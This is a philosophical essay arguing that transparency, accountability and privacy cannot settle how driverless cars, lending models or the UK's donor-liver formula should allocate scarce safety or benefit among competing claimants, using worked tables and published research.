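# Why structural ethics cannot settle competing claims to safety

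## Structural ethics and competing claims to safety

Structural ethics is the set of principles that govern how people build an automated system, what they disclose about it, who answers for its failures and what happens to the data it collects. Familiar examples are transparency, accountability and privacy. Distributive justice, a much older subject, is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with dividing benefits and burdens among people. Both apply wherever software allocates something that not everyone can have. Automated driving has become a standard example because a car on a collision course can sometimes protect one person only by endangering another.

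The term "structural ethics" in this sense comes from *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), a chapter by philosophers and roboticists on how a driverless car should behave when it cannot avoid harm to someone. The chapter distinguishes structural ethics from tactical ethics, the criteria that guide what a system does when it cannot satisfy everyone's claims. A company violates a structural principle if it hides the limits of its cars' software or collects road users' data for vaguely defined purposes. A rule that the car should protect a child on foot ahead of its own passenger belongs to tactical ethics, and the chapter argues that structural principles cannot supply such a rule.

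They explain the difference with a coffee machine that has no coin slot. A customer stands in front of it, and its program determines whether a cup comes out. Suppose observers notice that it serves young men and never old women. The machine does not classify customers by age or sex, but they can still recognise discrimination, so somebody has to constrain what the program may do. This case is easy to fix because the machine can serve everybody as long as there is enough coffee.

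In the paper's next version of the case, only one dose of sugar remains. The machine's user is very thirsty, and another person has dangerously low blood sugar. The operator can publish the program, appoint someone to answer complaints and keep the second person's medical condition confidential, and still not know who should get the sugar. Most people would probably want it to go to the person in danger, but they would decide this by comparing what each person stands to lose, which is a judgement about need.

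### When everyone's claims can be met

The two coffee cases differ in whether the claims are what Evans and colleagues call "jointly satisfiable", meaning that at least one available option meets all of them. If such an option exists, nobody has to lose, and the remaining ethical questions concern how people run the system. Otherwise, the claims compete. This test matches one in the philosophical work they draw on. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, a paper on dividing health resources, holds that everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, and that claims compete exactly when no choice satisfies them all. *On Limited Aggregation* restates this definition and adds that someone with nothing at stake has no claim.

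The authors use ordinary driving as an example of claims to safety that one car can satisfy together. On an open highway, the car need only keep its occupant safe. On the edge of a city, it must also leave longer gaps and slow down when it overtakes cyclists, but everyone can still get home unhurt. If a collision is unavoidable, and braking in a straight line would injure a pedestrian while swerving would injure the passenger, no manoeuvre satisfies both claims.

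The same division appears in the software that Evans and colleagues describe. Normally, the planning program excludes manoeuvres that it predicts will end in a collision and chooses the best of the rest. When it predicts a collision for every manoeuvre, it instead compares the harm that each would do to each person.

However, pairing ordinary driving with structural ethics, and crashes with tactical ethics, is not quite accurate. Danger alone does not make claims compete. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) cites the safety scenarios in United Nations guidelines for automated vehicles, in which another car cuts in or the car ahead brakes. These are emergencies, or close to it, but they are ethically straightforward because everyone involved gains when the car avoids the crash. Everyday traffic also contains conflicts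 in which the right behaviour is unclear and no crash is imminent.

Evans and colleagues assign regular driving to structural ethics, yet they propose a formula that already distributes risk in normal driving as well as in collisions. The formula weights a car's closeness to each road user by the strength of that person's claim relative to the passenger's, so a car approaching someone with a stronger claim would slow down or keep further away.

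Whether claims to safety compete depends largely on what each person has a claim to. If people claim only that the car should not hit them, a well-driven car satisfies everyone's claim on nearly every trip. But if each person has a claim to the lowest risk the car could give them, the claims compete constantly. For example, a car that swings wide of a cyclist moves closer to oncoming traffic. The paper's description of ordinary driving seems to assume the first kind of claim, while its formula seems to assume something nearer the second. The paper's test still works, but it classifies sets of claims, and a set can fail the test even when no crash is close. If anything, this makes the gap the paper identifies in structural ethics wider than its collision example suggests.

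### Claims, scarce goods and allocation rules

In this debate, philosophers use "claim" to mean a reason, owed to a particular person, to give that person a good or spare them a harm. Other reasons can outweigh it. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same theory, treats each road user's claim as counting towards an action without settling it. The thirsty user therefore has a claim to the sugar even if the other person's claim defeats it. Claims differ in strength, and the paper adds a further weight, the valence, to reflect what the public finds acceptable.

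A good is scarce, whatever its price, when there is too little of it to satisfy all the claims on it. Sugar is cheap, but it is scarce at the coffee machine when only one dose remains and two people have a claim to it.

An allocation rule uses facts about people and options to determine who gets what, or who bears what. "First come, first served" and "the person in most danger goes first" are both allocation rules. A rule has to be complete enough to give an answer. "Serve people in order of priority" is not yet a rule, because it leaves open whether priority depends on arrival or need.

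Economists use a simplified mathematical model of competing claims, which *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys. In this model, a claim is an amount. A claims problem consists of a list of claims, c₁ to cₙ, and an endowment E that is no greater than their sum. A rule assigns exactly one division of E to every such problem. Nobody may receive less than zero or more than they claimed, and the awards must add up to E.

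Those conditions can leave many divisions open. Suppose a clinic has 60 doses of a medicine, and one patient needs 30 while another needs 90. The conditions allow any division that gives the first patient between 0 and 30 doses and the second patient the rest. Choosing a single division requires adding a view about fair shares.

The model also assumes that people can divide the good freely, but many goods can't be divided this way. The game theorist H. P. Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, points out that almost anything can be divided if damage is acceptable. When people call a thing indivisible, they usually mean that it loses much of its value in pieces. At the partition of India in 1947, officials tore a dictionary in two and gave Pakistan A to K and India the rest. The last dose of sugar may be indivisible in this sense, if half a dose would be too little to help the person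 with low blood sugar. The choice between braking and swerving is also indivisible, since half of each may well be worse for everyone. People can often still divide something attached to the good, such as turns at using it or chances of getting it.

### Goods to share and harms to bear

The sugar is a benefit and the collision is a harm, so the analogy between them needs some defence. The basic case is that being spared a harm is a good, and going without a good that one has a claim to is a loss. Institutions allocate both benefits and harms. The economist Alvin Roth (1993), reviewing Jon Elster's *Local Justice*, lists Elster's examples, which include choosing who serves in the army in wartime and who receives a donated organ or a college place.

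Young makes the parallel explicit by applying the same eight methods to a painting that two heirs both want and a hazardous waste dump that no town wants. The heirs can cut the canvas in half, and the towns can each take a portion of the waste. Either group can toss a coin, compensate whoever comes off worse, or rank the candidates by some criterion. The question is recognisably the same in both cases, although a few methods make little sense when transferred. Rotation, for example, would have everyone take a turn living near the dump.

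Dividing what is available can give a different answer from dividing what is missing. In the clinic example, one patient needs 30 doses and the other needs 90, but only 60 are available. If the doctors share the available doses equally, each patient gets 30. If they share the missing doses equally, each patient goes 30 short, so the first gets nothing and the second gets 60. These two divisions are at opposite ends of the permitted range. Thomson calls such a pair of rules dual, because one divides what is available in the same way that the other divides what is missing. Some rules are their own duals and give the same answer either way. For the others, the instruction "treat everyone equally" is incomplete unless it specifies whether it applies to gains or losses.

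Voorhoeve limits his argument to public action against harms that arise naturally, such as illness. A car that swerves into a cyclist causes an injury, whereas a clinic that runs out of medicine fails to prevent harm. Many people think it worse to cause a harm than to allow one. Anyone who agrees may want different allocation rules for the two cases, but would still need a rule for each.

### Ideas with similar names

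Structural injustice is a different subject from structural ethics. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim take the concept from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. It concerns unjust outcomes that norms, institutions and material conditions produce together, often without any one person doing wrong. Their main example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It accurately predicted medical spending, which its developers used as a proxy for need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Himmelreich and Lim rely on a theory of justice, one of the two components of their approach, to call that outcome unjust. Structural ethics as Evans and colleagues define it has no such component, so an argument about the limits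 of transparency and privacy does not apply to the study of structural injustice.

Brey (2014) used the phrase "structural ethics" earlier, in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, for the study of networks of people and artefacts and the moral outcomes they produce, including unjust distributions of goods. His version therefore covers matters that Evans and colleagues would assign to tactical ethics. Ratti uses "structural" in a third sense in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, to describe the components of a machine-learning system, such as its training data.

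The ethics of designers is closer to structural ethics. Evans and colleagues take the term from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and present structural ethics as an extension of her category. Both concern the conduct of human beings rather than the behaviour of machines, but structural ethics also covers service providers, regulators and others with a part in the system. Although designers write the allocation rule, the ethics of designers covers only how they go about choosing it, for instance whether they disclose the rule and answer for its results. It does not determine which rule they ought to choose.

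### Who makes the choice

Evans and colleagues argue that a car does not deliberate about right and wrong, because a computer runs algorithms over symbols and numbers that mean nothing to it. People do the deliberating beforehand. Experts list the facts about a setting that may matter morally, such as the fact that one of the people at risk is the car's passenger. They then write a procedure, which Evans and colleagues call a profile, that fixes how the car responds to those facts. Under the division of labour described in the 2020 paper, the designers compare principles and the car acts on the one they chose. Data can help set the numbers in the procedure, but people still select the test cases and decide which results are acceptable.

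The choice of rule matters because ordinary rules can conflict. Evans and colleagues' examples include a rule that always protects the most vulnerable road user in an unavoidable collision and a rule that protects the passenger unless doing so would kill somebody else. Suppose that a cyclist faces a broken leg and the passenger a broken wrist. The first rule protects the cyclist and the second protects the passenger, and a programmer could implement either. Evans and colleagues therefore consider coding a rule easier than selecting one and justifying it to society.

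They would guide the selection by public expectation. They hold that a good profile tracks common-sense morality, ideally with the help of empirical studies of what people find acceptable. That is reasonable for a car that has to share the road with everyone, but a majority can be comfortable with a rule that treats a minority unfairly. The thesis at issue is that transparency, accountability and privacy, however fully designers honour them, do not determine who should receive protection when a system cannot protect everyone. The main reply is that people disagree so deeply about fair shares that the most anyone can ask for is a fair and public process for choosing the rule.

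## The argument that transparency, accountability and privacy leave the choice open

Evans and colleagues state their case against structural ethics in a few sentences and leave the steps unstated. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Transparency, accountability and privacy govern how people disclose an allocation rule, answer for it and supply it with data.
2. Two rules can use the same data, rank people differently and still satisfy all three principles equally well.
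3. So the principles cannot choose between those two rules.

The principles can exclude a great many rules without undermining the argument. The argument requires only that they favour neither of two rules that differ on something important. It also assumes that a principle favours one rule over another only if the first satisfies it better, which is hard to deny.

### Three manoeuvres and three rules

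Suppose a car cannot avoid a collision but can make one of three manoeuvres. For each one, its software estimates the expected harm to the passenger, a cyclist and a pedestrian. To do this, it multiplies the severity of each injury a person might suffer by its probability and adds the results. If death has a severity of 100, a person with a 60% chance of dying and no chance of a lesser injury has an expected harm of 60. The figures below are invented.

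| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A programmer could select any of the three options with a one-line rule. A total-harm rule selects the row with the lowest sum, which is A. Maximin selects the option whose worst-off person is least badly off, which is B. An equal-harm rule selects the option with the smallest gap between people, which is C.

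All three rules need the same nine numbers. Evans and colleagues also give three alternative rules, inspired by the philosophers John Rawls, John Stuart Mill and John Broome. These rules all start from the same estimates, which depend on the probable change in speed and the type of road user.

Testing the second premise requires definitions of the principles. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) reviews 200 sets of AI guidelines and gives a short definition of each principle found in them.

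Transparency, on their account, can concern an organisation or an algorithm. Non-experts should be able to understand the information, and auditors should be able to check it when necessary. A carmaker could meet this standard with any of the three rules by publishing the rule, the method for estimating harm and the known limits of the estimates. Suppose the pedestrian later asks why the car hit her. Under the total-harm rule, the company could answer that any other manoeuvre would have caused more harm overall. Under maximin, it could answer that any other manoeuvre would have left somebody facing more than 35. Under the equal-harm rule, it could answer that everyone faced the same harm. Each answer is true, short and easy to check against the car's records. She may find one much harder to accept than the others, but not because the company has hidden anything.

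Accountability means that developers and operators comply with regulators and answer for their actions and the effects of their technology. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), an earlier review of 84 documents, found that guidelines rarely define accountability. Some ask companies to settle legal liability in advance, and others concentrate on remedies afterwards. The carmaker can do both under any of the rules. It can name a responsible executive, report the crash, submit to an investigation and compensate whoever was hurt.

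Privacy is a person's right to control how others obtain and use their personal information. Corrêa and colleagues link it to informed consent, anonymity and data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than a purpose requires. Since the three rules use the same inputs, the car can collect, protect and delete the same data whichever rule it runs.

The first premise also fits the content of the guidelines. Under the heading of transparency, Jobin and colleagues found calls to disclose source code, uses of data, limitations, possible impacts and who is responsible. A company could disclose all of this and still follow an indefensible rule. Jobin and colleagues also mention the view that transparency is "proethical", meaning that it helps or hinders other ethical practices but is not itself an ethical principle.

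Accountability is harder to keep neutral, because liability costs money and companies respond to costs. If the injuries in the table are certain to happen and the carmaker must pay €1,000 per point of harm, manoeuvre A costs it €60,000, B €75,000 and C €120,000, so a company that wants to save money will prefer the total-harm rule. If courts instead penalise severe injuries more steeply, so that damages rise with the square of the harm in each injury, A scores 3,600, B 2,225 and C 4,800, and B is cheapest. Liability can therefore push the company towards a particular rule, but which rule depends on the schedule of damages. The principle of accountability doesn't determine how steeply damages should rise, so whoever sets the schedule has to judge how bad it is to concentrate harm on one person.

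### Rules that the principles exclude

Some rules do fail the tests. A carmaker might program its cars to protect the person with the highest income, or whoever subscribes to its premium service, but it would presumably want to keep such a rule secret. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls ruled out principles that depend on this kind of secrecy. He required principles of justice to be public, so that people can know which principles govern their society, know that others know them too, and still accept them.

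Publicity in Rawls's sense demands more than disclosure. A company that printed its premium-subscriber rule on the first page of the owner's manual would be fully transparent about it. The rule would still fail Rawls's test, but only because the people it endangers could not accept it. That judgement concerns how the rule treats them, so anyone who includes publicity in the principle of transparency adds some distributive justice to that principle.

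Even this stronger test leaves a choice. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) draw a related standard from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which deploying a system is ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject the decision. This standard seems to rule out C in the table. All three people face less harm under B, so each has a reason to reject a rule that selects C, and the only defence of that rule seems to be that equality matters for its own sake.

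Transparency, accountability and privacy do not settle the choice between A and B. Under A, the pedestrian faces 60 when she could have faced 35. Under B, the cyclist faces 30 when he could have faced nothing, and the passenger faces 10. Someone has an objection to each rule, and each rule has a respectable public defence. Deciding whose objection is reasonable to press requires comparing the strength of the claims, which the principles were supposed to settle. The table's third row is the weak part of the example, but the argument needs only the other two rows.

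Opaque rules are another exception. A company might train a neural network on thousands of crash scenarios and let it choose the manoeuvre. Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven, in *Ethics of AI*, point out that computer scientists can explain how deep learning systems work in general, but lack explanations for individual outputs. If transparency requires an explanation that an injured pedestrian can understand, a one-line rule would meet the requirement but the network would not.

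In the simple case, this excludes the network because it is opaque, whether it picks A or B from the table. Maximin would also pick B, and would provide an explanation. But some patterns of allocation may be too intricate for anyone to state. A network might combine dozens of features that matter to people in a way that no short rule reproduces. A strict demand for explanation would then exclude the pattern itself, and would favour simple rules over subtle ones.

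This has drawbacks for the people the system serves. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, discuss a British parliamentary committee's view that no AI system should have a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. They reply that some diagnostic algorithms cannot meet that standard but outperform doctors and might save lives. A patient could reasonably prefer a better diagnosis to a fully explained one.

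Ranking rules by how well they satisfy the principles, instead of asking only whether they pass, doesn't solve the problem, because it can favour a rule that ignores what happens to people. The most transparent and private rule available is probably "always brake in a straight line". Anyone can understand it, and it uses no information about anybody. It would amount to manoeuvre A on one street and B on another, depending on where people were standing. There may be good arguments for such a rule, such as predictability, but its disregard for the outcome doesn't count in its favour.

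### How privacy changes who gets protected

The principles affect the outcome more directly in the third exception, a rule that needs private data. In Evans and colleagues' theory, a road user's valence, the weight that reflects public expectations, can depend on age group or gender as well as on whether the person is walking, cycling or driving. A rule that gives priority to children therefore requires the car to estimate who is a child. If respect for privacy forbids such estimates, the car cannot apply the rule.

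The effect can extend to rules that nobody thought involved personal data. Suppose the pedestrian in the table is an old woman whose bones break easily, and her figures of 60, 35 and 40 take her age into account. The carmaker then stops estimating anyone's age, out of respect for privacy. The software now treats her as an average adult and scores the same three collisions at 24, 14 and 16.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian, as estimated | Pedestrian, in fact |
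|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 24 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 14 | 35 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 16 | 40 |

Maximin previously selected B, but with the new estimates it selects A, because the highest figure in row A is 24 and the highest in row B is the cyclist's 30. The woman's real expected harm rises from 35 to 60. The company has only removed the fact on which part of her claim rests, and nobody has changed the rule or decided that her claim is weaker.

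The same would happen at the coffee machine if its program were not allowed access to information about anyone's low blood sugar. The program could not then take into account the reason for giving the last dose to the sick person.

Privacy can therefore favor one allocation over another, which makes it less administrative than the first premise suggests. But that does not make it a good basis for choosing between allocations. Its effect depends on which facts happen to be sensitive and how the rule would have used them. If the rule had given less protection to old people, hiding the pedestrian's age would have helped her. Privacy provides no reason in either case for giving her more or less protection.

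Data minimisation cannot supply the missing reason either, because it limits data to what a purpose requires, and the choice of rule sets that purpose. If the car is meant to protect the most fragile person, it needs a rough estimate of how fragile people are, so data minimisation permits collecting one. The estimate is unnecessary if the car is meant to minimise the number of collisions.

People also have claims to privacy itself. Porter and colleagues list invasions of privacy among the harms that a driverless taxi could cause, along with injury and distress. Whittlestone and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's work with the Royal Free Hospital in London, where protecting patients' data conflicted with diagnosing acute kidney injury earlier. Understood this way, privacy is one of the goods to distribute, and an argument about how to weigh it against safety is an argument about competing claims.

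The second premise still holds as stated, since it is about rules that use the same data. Once people have decided what data the car may use, several rules remain that use exactly those data but differ in whom they protect.

### Principles of fairness and non-maleficence

A defender of AI principles can fairly object that transparency, accountability and privacy are a selective list. Most published lists also include fairness, and many include non-maleficence, the duty not to do harm. Both seem to concern what happens to people.

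The complaint is right about the lists of principles. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed in 2019, 73 included transparency, 68 justice or fairness, 60 non-maleficence, 60 responsibility and 47 privacy. No principle appeared in all of them. Fairness was even more common in other reviews, and Corrêa and colleagues report that a 2020 study of 36 documents found it in every one. A review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) reported agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement about what to do in practice.

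Later work shows a similar set of principles, though the order varies. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis of 70 guidelines in which transparency, privacy and accountability were dominant. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted 127 mentions of transparency, 112 of privacy, 98 of accountability and 86 of fairness in the European Union's AI ethics guidelines and its AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy as the four principles that have survived into legislation. It adds that none of its sources on fairness specifies which criterion of fairness to use.

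Counts like these show which principles institutions want to be seen to endorse, but little about what they mean by them. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines mostly interpret justice as the prevention of bias and discrimination. This interpretation excludes some allocation rules, including whatever led the coffee machine to serve young men and never old women. But none of the three rules in the crash example refers to race, sex or any other protected characteristic. A regulator who tested them for discrimination might find a problem in the estimates of harm, or in a rule's effects over many crashes, but no instruction to treat anybody as less important.

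Many of the methods that guidelines propose for achieving justice are structural. Jobin and colleagues list transparency, auditing, rights of appeal and a more diverse workforce. A few documents call for attention to how benefits are distributed, which is closer to what the crash case needs, but this does not establish which distribution is fair.

Non-maleficence is less helpful than fairness in this case. Strictly interpreted, it forbids causing foreseeable harm. Every row of the table contains foreseeable harm, so the principle forbids A, B and C and gives no guidance on which to choose. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because the car is already moving and continuing in a straight line is one of its manoeuvres.

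People usually respond by softening the principle to "do as little harm as possible". That rules out C, which is worse than B for everyone, but it is ambiguous between A and B. A causes less total harm and harms one person instead of three, while B causes less harm to the person worst affected. The guidelines in Jobin and colleagues' review are no more definite. Where damage may be unavoidable, they recommend assessing, reducing and mitigating the risks and making clear who is liable. But reducing the pedestrian's risk from 60 to 35 means increasing the cyclist's from 0 to 30.

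Porter and colleagues soften the principle in another way, by forbidding only unjustified harm. They suggest that a risk may be justifiable if it is small and improbable, if the people who bear it also benefit, or if the benefits are overriding. This is sensible, but it still leaves open which harms are unjustified. To say whether manoeuvre B complies, one must first know whether 35 for the pedestrian justifies 30 for the cyclist.

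Their framework as a whole is a better reply than the usual list, because it treats justice as a principle about distribution and puts it above the others. Transparency has only a supporting role. They illustrate the framework with a driverless taxi service in a city centre. Assessors record who benefits from the service, who bears the remaining risks and whose autonomy it restricts. They then look for unacceptable combinations. If pedestrians would bear risk without benefiting, for instance, the operator must change the service or, failing that, not deploy it. The assessors also check whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example by being inaccessible to disabled passengers.

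These checks concern who gets what, so a plan could satisfy every demand for disclosure and still fail them. They show that a set of principles can constrain distribution if it is written to do so. But they apply mainly to the service as a whole. Pedestrians might benefit from safer streets and cleaner air whether the taxis use the total-harm rule or maximin, so both rules could pass. Porter and colleagues leave the rest to deliberation, in which engineers and other specialists meet the affected groups or their representatives and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. The principles alone therefore don't settle the choice, and whether a fair process can legitimately settle it is a separate question.

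*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that wide agreement on fairness lends authority to whichever rule people derive from it. Turning a principle into a requirement for a particular system involves further value judgements, and each of them needs its own justification. Supporters of the total-harm rule and supporters of maximin can both call their rule fair, so the near-universal endorsement of fairness is no evidence for either.

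### Why measures of fairness conflict

Computer scientists have tried to define fairness precisely, but their statistical measures usually cannot all be satisfied at once. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved versions of this in work they first circulated in 2016.

A bank might use a program to predict which loan applicants will default, and refuse those it flags. Three measures seem relevant to whether the program treats two groups of applicants fairly. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who would have defaulted. The miss rate is the share of defaulters the program fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of good payers it flags. It seems reasonable to want each measure to be the same for both groups.

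Suppose that precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in both groups. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of applicants who would default, which is 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other. The numbers below are for 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged applicants | 500 | 200 |
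| Would repay, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All who would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A good payer in the group with more defaults is four times as likely to be turned away as a good payer in the other group. The programmers cannot fix this by working harder on the false positive rate, because the other numbers already determine it. Writing *p* for the base rate, *v* for precision and *m* for the miss rate:

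false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as perfect precision, where nobody is wrongly flagged. If the bank lowered the first group's rate to 0.05 and kept precision at 0.8, it would wrongly flag 25 good payers, so it could correctly flag only 100 defaulters. It would miss the other 400, giving a miss rate of 0.8, compared with 0.2 in the second group.

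Each measure corresponds to a possible complaint. Good payers in the first group can complain that their false positive rate is higher. If the bank equalises the rates by lowering precision in the second group, people there can complain that a flag against them is less reliable. Whichever measure it chose, the bank could publish its choice, appoint someone to answer for it and protect all the data.

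The theorem establishes that "be fair" is often impossible to follow if it means satisfying all the plausible measures together. It does not prove that every measure is equally good, and someone may have excellent reasons to care more about wrongly refused loans than about the meaning of a flag. Because it concerns rates across groups, it is a parallel to the crash case and not a proof about it. It also assumes the recorded base rates are accurate, though the records may reflect earlier discrimination.

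Privacy also makes fairness harder to measure. Buijsman and colleagues note that measuring fairness between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, by race or gender for example. A bank that declines to collect this information cannot calculate any of the rates in the table for those groups, so it cannot tell which of its customers bear the errors.

The choice of measure also matters outside lending. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, examined guidance on applying AI principles in American and Australian military organisations. They observe that changing the metric for compliance with a principle changes the moral outcome. An organisation can comply with its principle of equity by one measure and breach it by another. They also criticise guidance that leaves people to resolve conflicts between principles without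 the necessary expertise.

### How this differs from other complaints about principles

This argument differs from more familiar criticisms of AI principles, though it is easily mistaken for one of them. The most dismissive critics call such principles meaningless or toothless. Mittelstadt makes more careful objections, as do Whittlestone and colleagues, but they identify a different problem, which would need a different remedy.

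Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine, where ethical principles have had considerable influence. He argues that AI developers lack four things that helped principles work there: common aims and a duty to put the client's interests first, a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional sanctions. His remedies include licensing developers of high-risk systems and examining the ethics of companies and their business models as well as those of individual engineers.

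Much of this is a worry about whether anyone will act on the principles. Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. The argument about competing claims instead assumes full compliance. Its carmaker honours transparency, accountability and privacy completely, with licensed engineers and an effective regulator, and still has to choose between A and B.

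Whittlestone and colleagues argue that principles are too general to guide action, that they conflict in practice, and that different groups interpret them differently. They recommend studying the resulting tensions directly, such as the one between using personal data to improve public services and respecting people's privacy. Some tensions require a hard choice, but others may disappear as technology improves, for example when researchers find ways to make an accurate model easier to interpret.

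In the crash case, the conflict is between people, not between transparency and privacy, since the car can comply with both principles under either rule. Even a completely precise definition of transparency, down to the format of the crash report, would not specify whom the car should protect, so vagueness is not the main problem. Better technology might make such crashes rarer, which would be very valuable, but it would not determine what the car should do in those that remain.

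The arguments are most alike on fairness. Whittlestone and colleagues cite an older criticism of medical ethics, by K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, that the principle of justice doesn't define what is just and leaves people to decide for themselves. They also ask how to balance the interests of different groups when a system benefits one and harms another. Mittelstadt similarly calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, whose meaning depends on a person's wider political and philosophical beliefs. Both papers would therefore probably accept that adding "fairness" to a list of principles cannot decide between the total-harm rule and maximin. They treat this as one instance of a general problem with abstract principles, whereas Evans and colleagues think it calls for a separate branch of ethics.

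Medicine helps distinguish the complaints because it has most of what Mittelstadt finds missing in AI. Doctors share a professional culture, can lose their licences and have a duty to promote the health of the patient in front of them. That duty doesn't help decide between two patients who need the same organ, each with a doctor who is rightly on their side. Hospitals with these norms and sanctions still needed a rule for allocating organs, and Britain wrote its rule for donor livers as a formula.

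## The British formula for allocating donor livers

Britain has too few donor livers for the people who need them. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public agency that runs organ donation in the UK, counted 781 patients on the liver transplant list at the end of March 2025. Until 2018, a donated liver usually went first to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors gave it to the sickest suitable patient on their own list. Most centres measured sickness with a score called UKELD, which is calculated from a few blood tests.

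In March 2018 the agency replaced this arrangement with the National Liver Offering Scheme, which ranks most adult patients across the country by a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. The scheme's designers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, list three aims in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024): a more transparent process, the longest overall survival for people on the list, and fairer access to transplants. The first aim is structural, and the other two concern who benefits.

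### How the score works

When a liver becomes available, the formula estimates two survival curves for each compatible patient. One gives the patient's chance of still being alive at each moment over the next five years without a transplant. The other gives the same chance if the patient receives this particular liver. The area under a survival curve is the average time that such a patient would live within the five years, and the score is the difference between the two areas:

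TBS = ∫₀⁵ *S*ₜ(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀⁵ *S*ᵥᵥ(*t*) d*t*

Here *S*ₜ is the curve with a transplant, *S*ᵥᵥ is the curve while waiting without one, and the result is converted from years to days. A patient certain to die at once without the liver and certain to survive five years with it would score about 1,826.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for hospital staff, lists some of the 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor that go into the calculation. They include both people's ages, the patient's diagnosis and the donor's cause of death. Statisticians used the records of earlier patients to estimate how much each fact matters, with separate models for patients with and without liver cancer.

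The score allocates only some donor livers. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the most urgent patients go ahead of everyone the score ranks, and a random draw sends about a tenth of the remaining livers to a separate list for rarer conditions. The score also applies only to livers from donors whose brains have died. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to the local centre, where doctors choose the patient.

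### Four rules, one group of patients

Before adopting the score, the agency's statisticians simulated what it and other rules would have done with 1,287 patients and 629 donors from 2013. The last column adds up everyone's expected years of survival, on the list and after a transplant.

| Rule | Who gets the liver | Died, or became too ill | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | The local centre's choice | 93 | 4,581 |
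| Need | Shortest predicted survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | Longest predicted survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | Largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

The agency could have published and defended any of these formulas, so the choice between them is an example of the argument's second premise. The working group's brief settled the choice: it was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from registration. The benefit formula did best by those measures. But both measures are totals, so a formula scores the same whether the extra years go to people aged 30 or people aged 65.

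The benefit rule did slightly better than the need rule, with the same number of deaths and 75 more patient-years, or about 1.4%. Compared with existing practice, the benefit rule gained 681 patient-years and the need rule gained 606. Anyone who thought that the sickest patient has the strongest claim could have chosen the need rule and given up few patient-years.

### How the score treats age

In 2024 researchers studied how the formula treats older and younger patients. They began with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom doctors in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The researchers combined the records with synthetic data to calculate scores, so their results show how the formula behaves, not who received a liver.

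| Median for each group | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD (severity of disease) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Subtracting the second row from the third gives 1,336 and 712, which are close to the scores in the last row. They differ slightly because the median of a set of differences can differ from the difference between two medians. Nearly all of the older group's advantage comes from predicted survival while waiting, which differs by 598 days between the groups. Predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days.

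Age had a large effect on priority. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to do so. The American and Eurotransplant programmes did not rank patients by age in this way.

The formula may still be right. UKELD does not include age, and a 65-year-old may well be frailer than a 35-year-old with the same blood results. If the older patient really would die within nine months and the younger would live for more than two years, the older patient's need is more urgent. The researchers also noted that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients, and that death rates had become equal across ages. Someone who thinks everybody should have the same chance of surviving the wait could reasonably call that an improvement.

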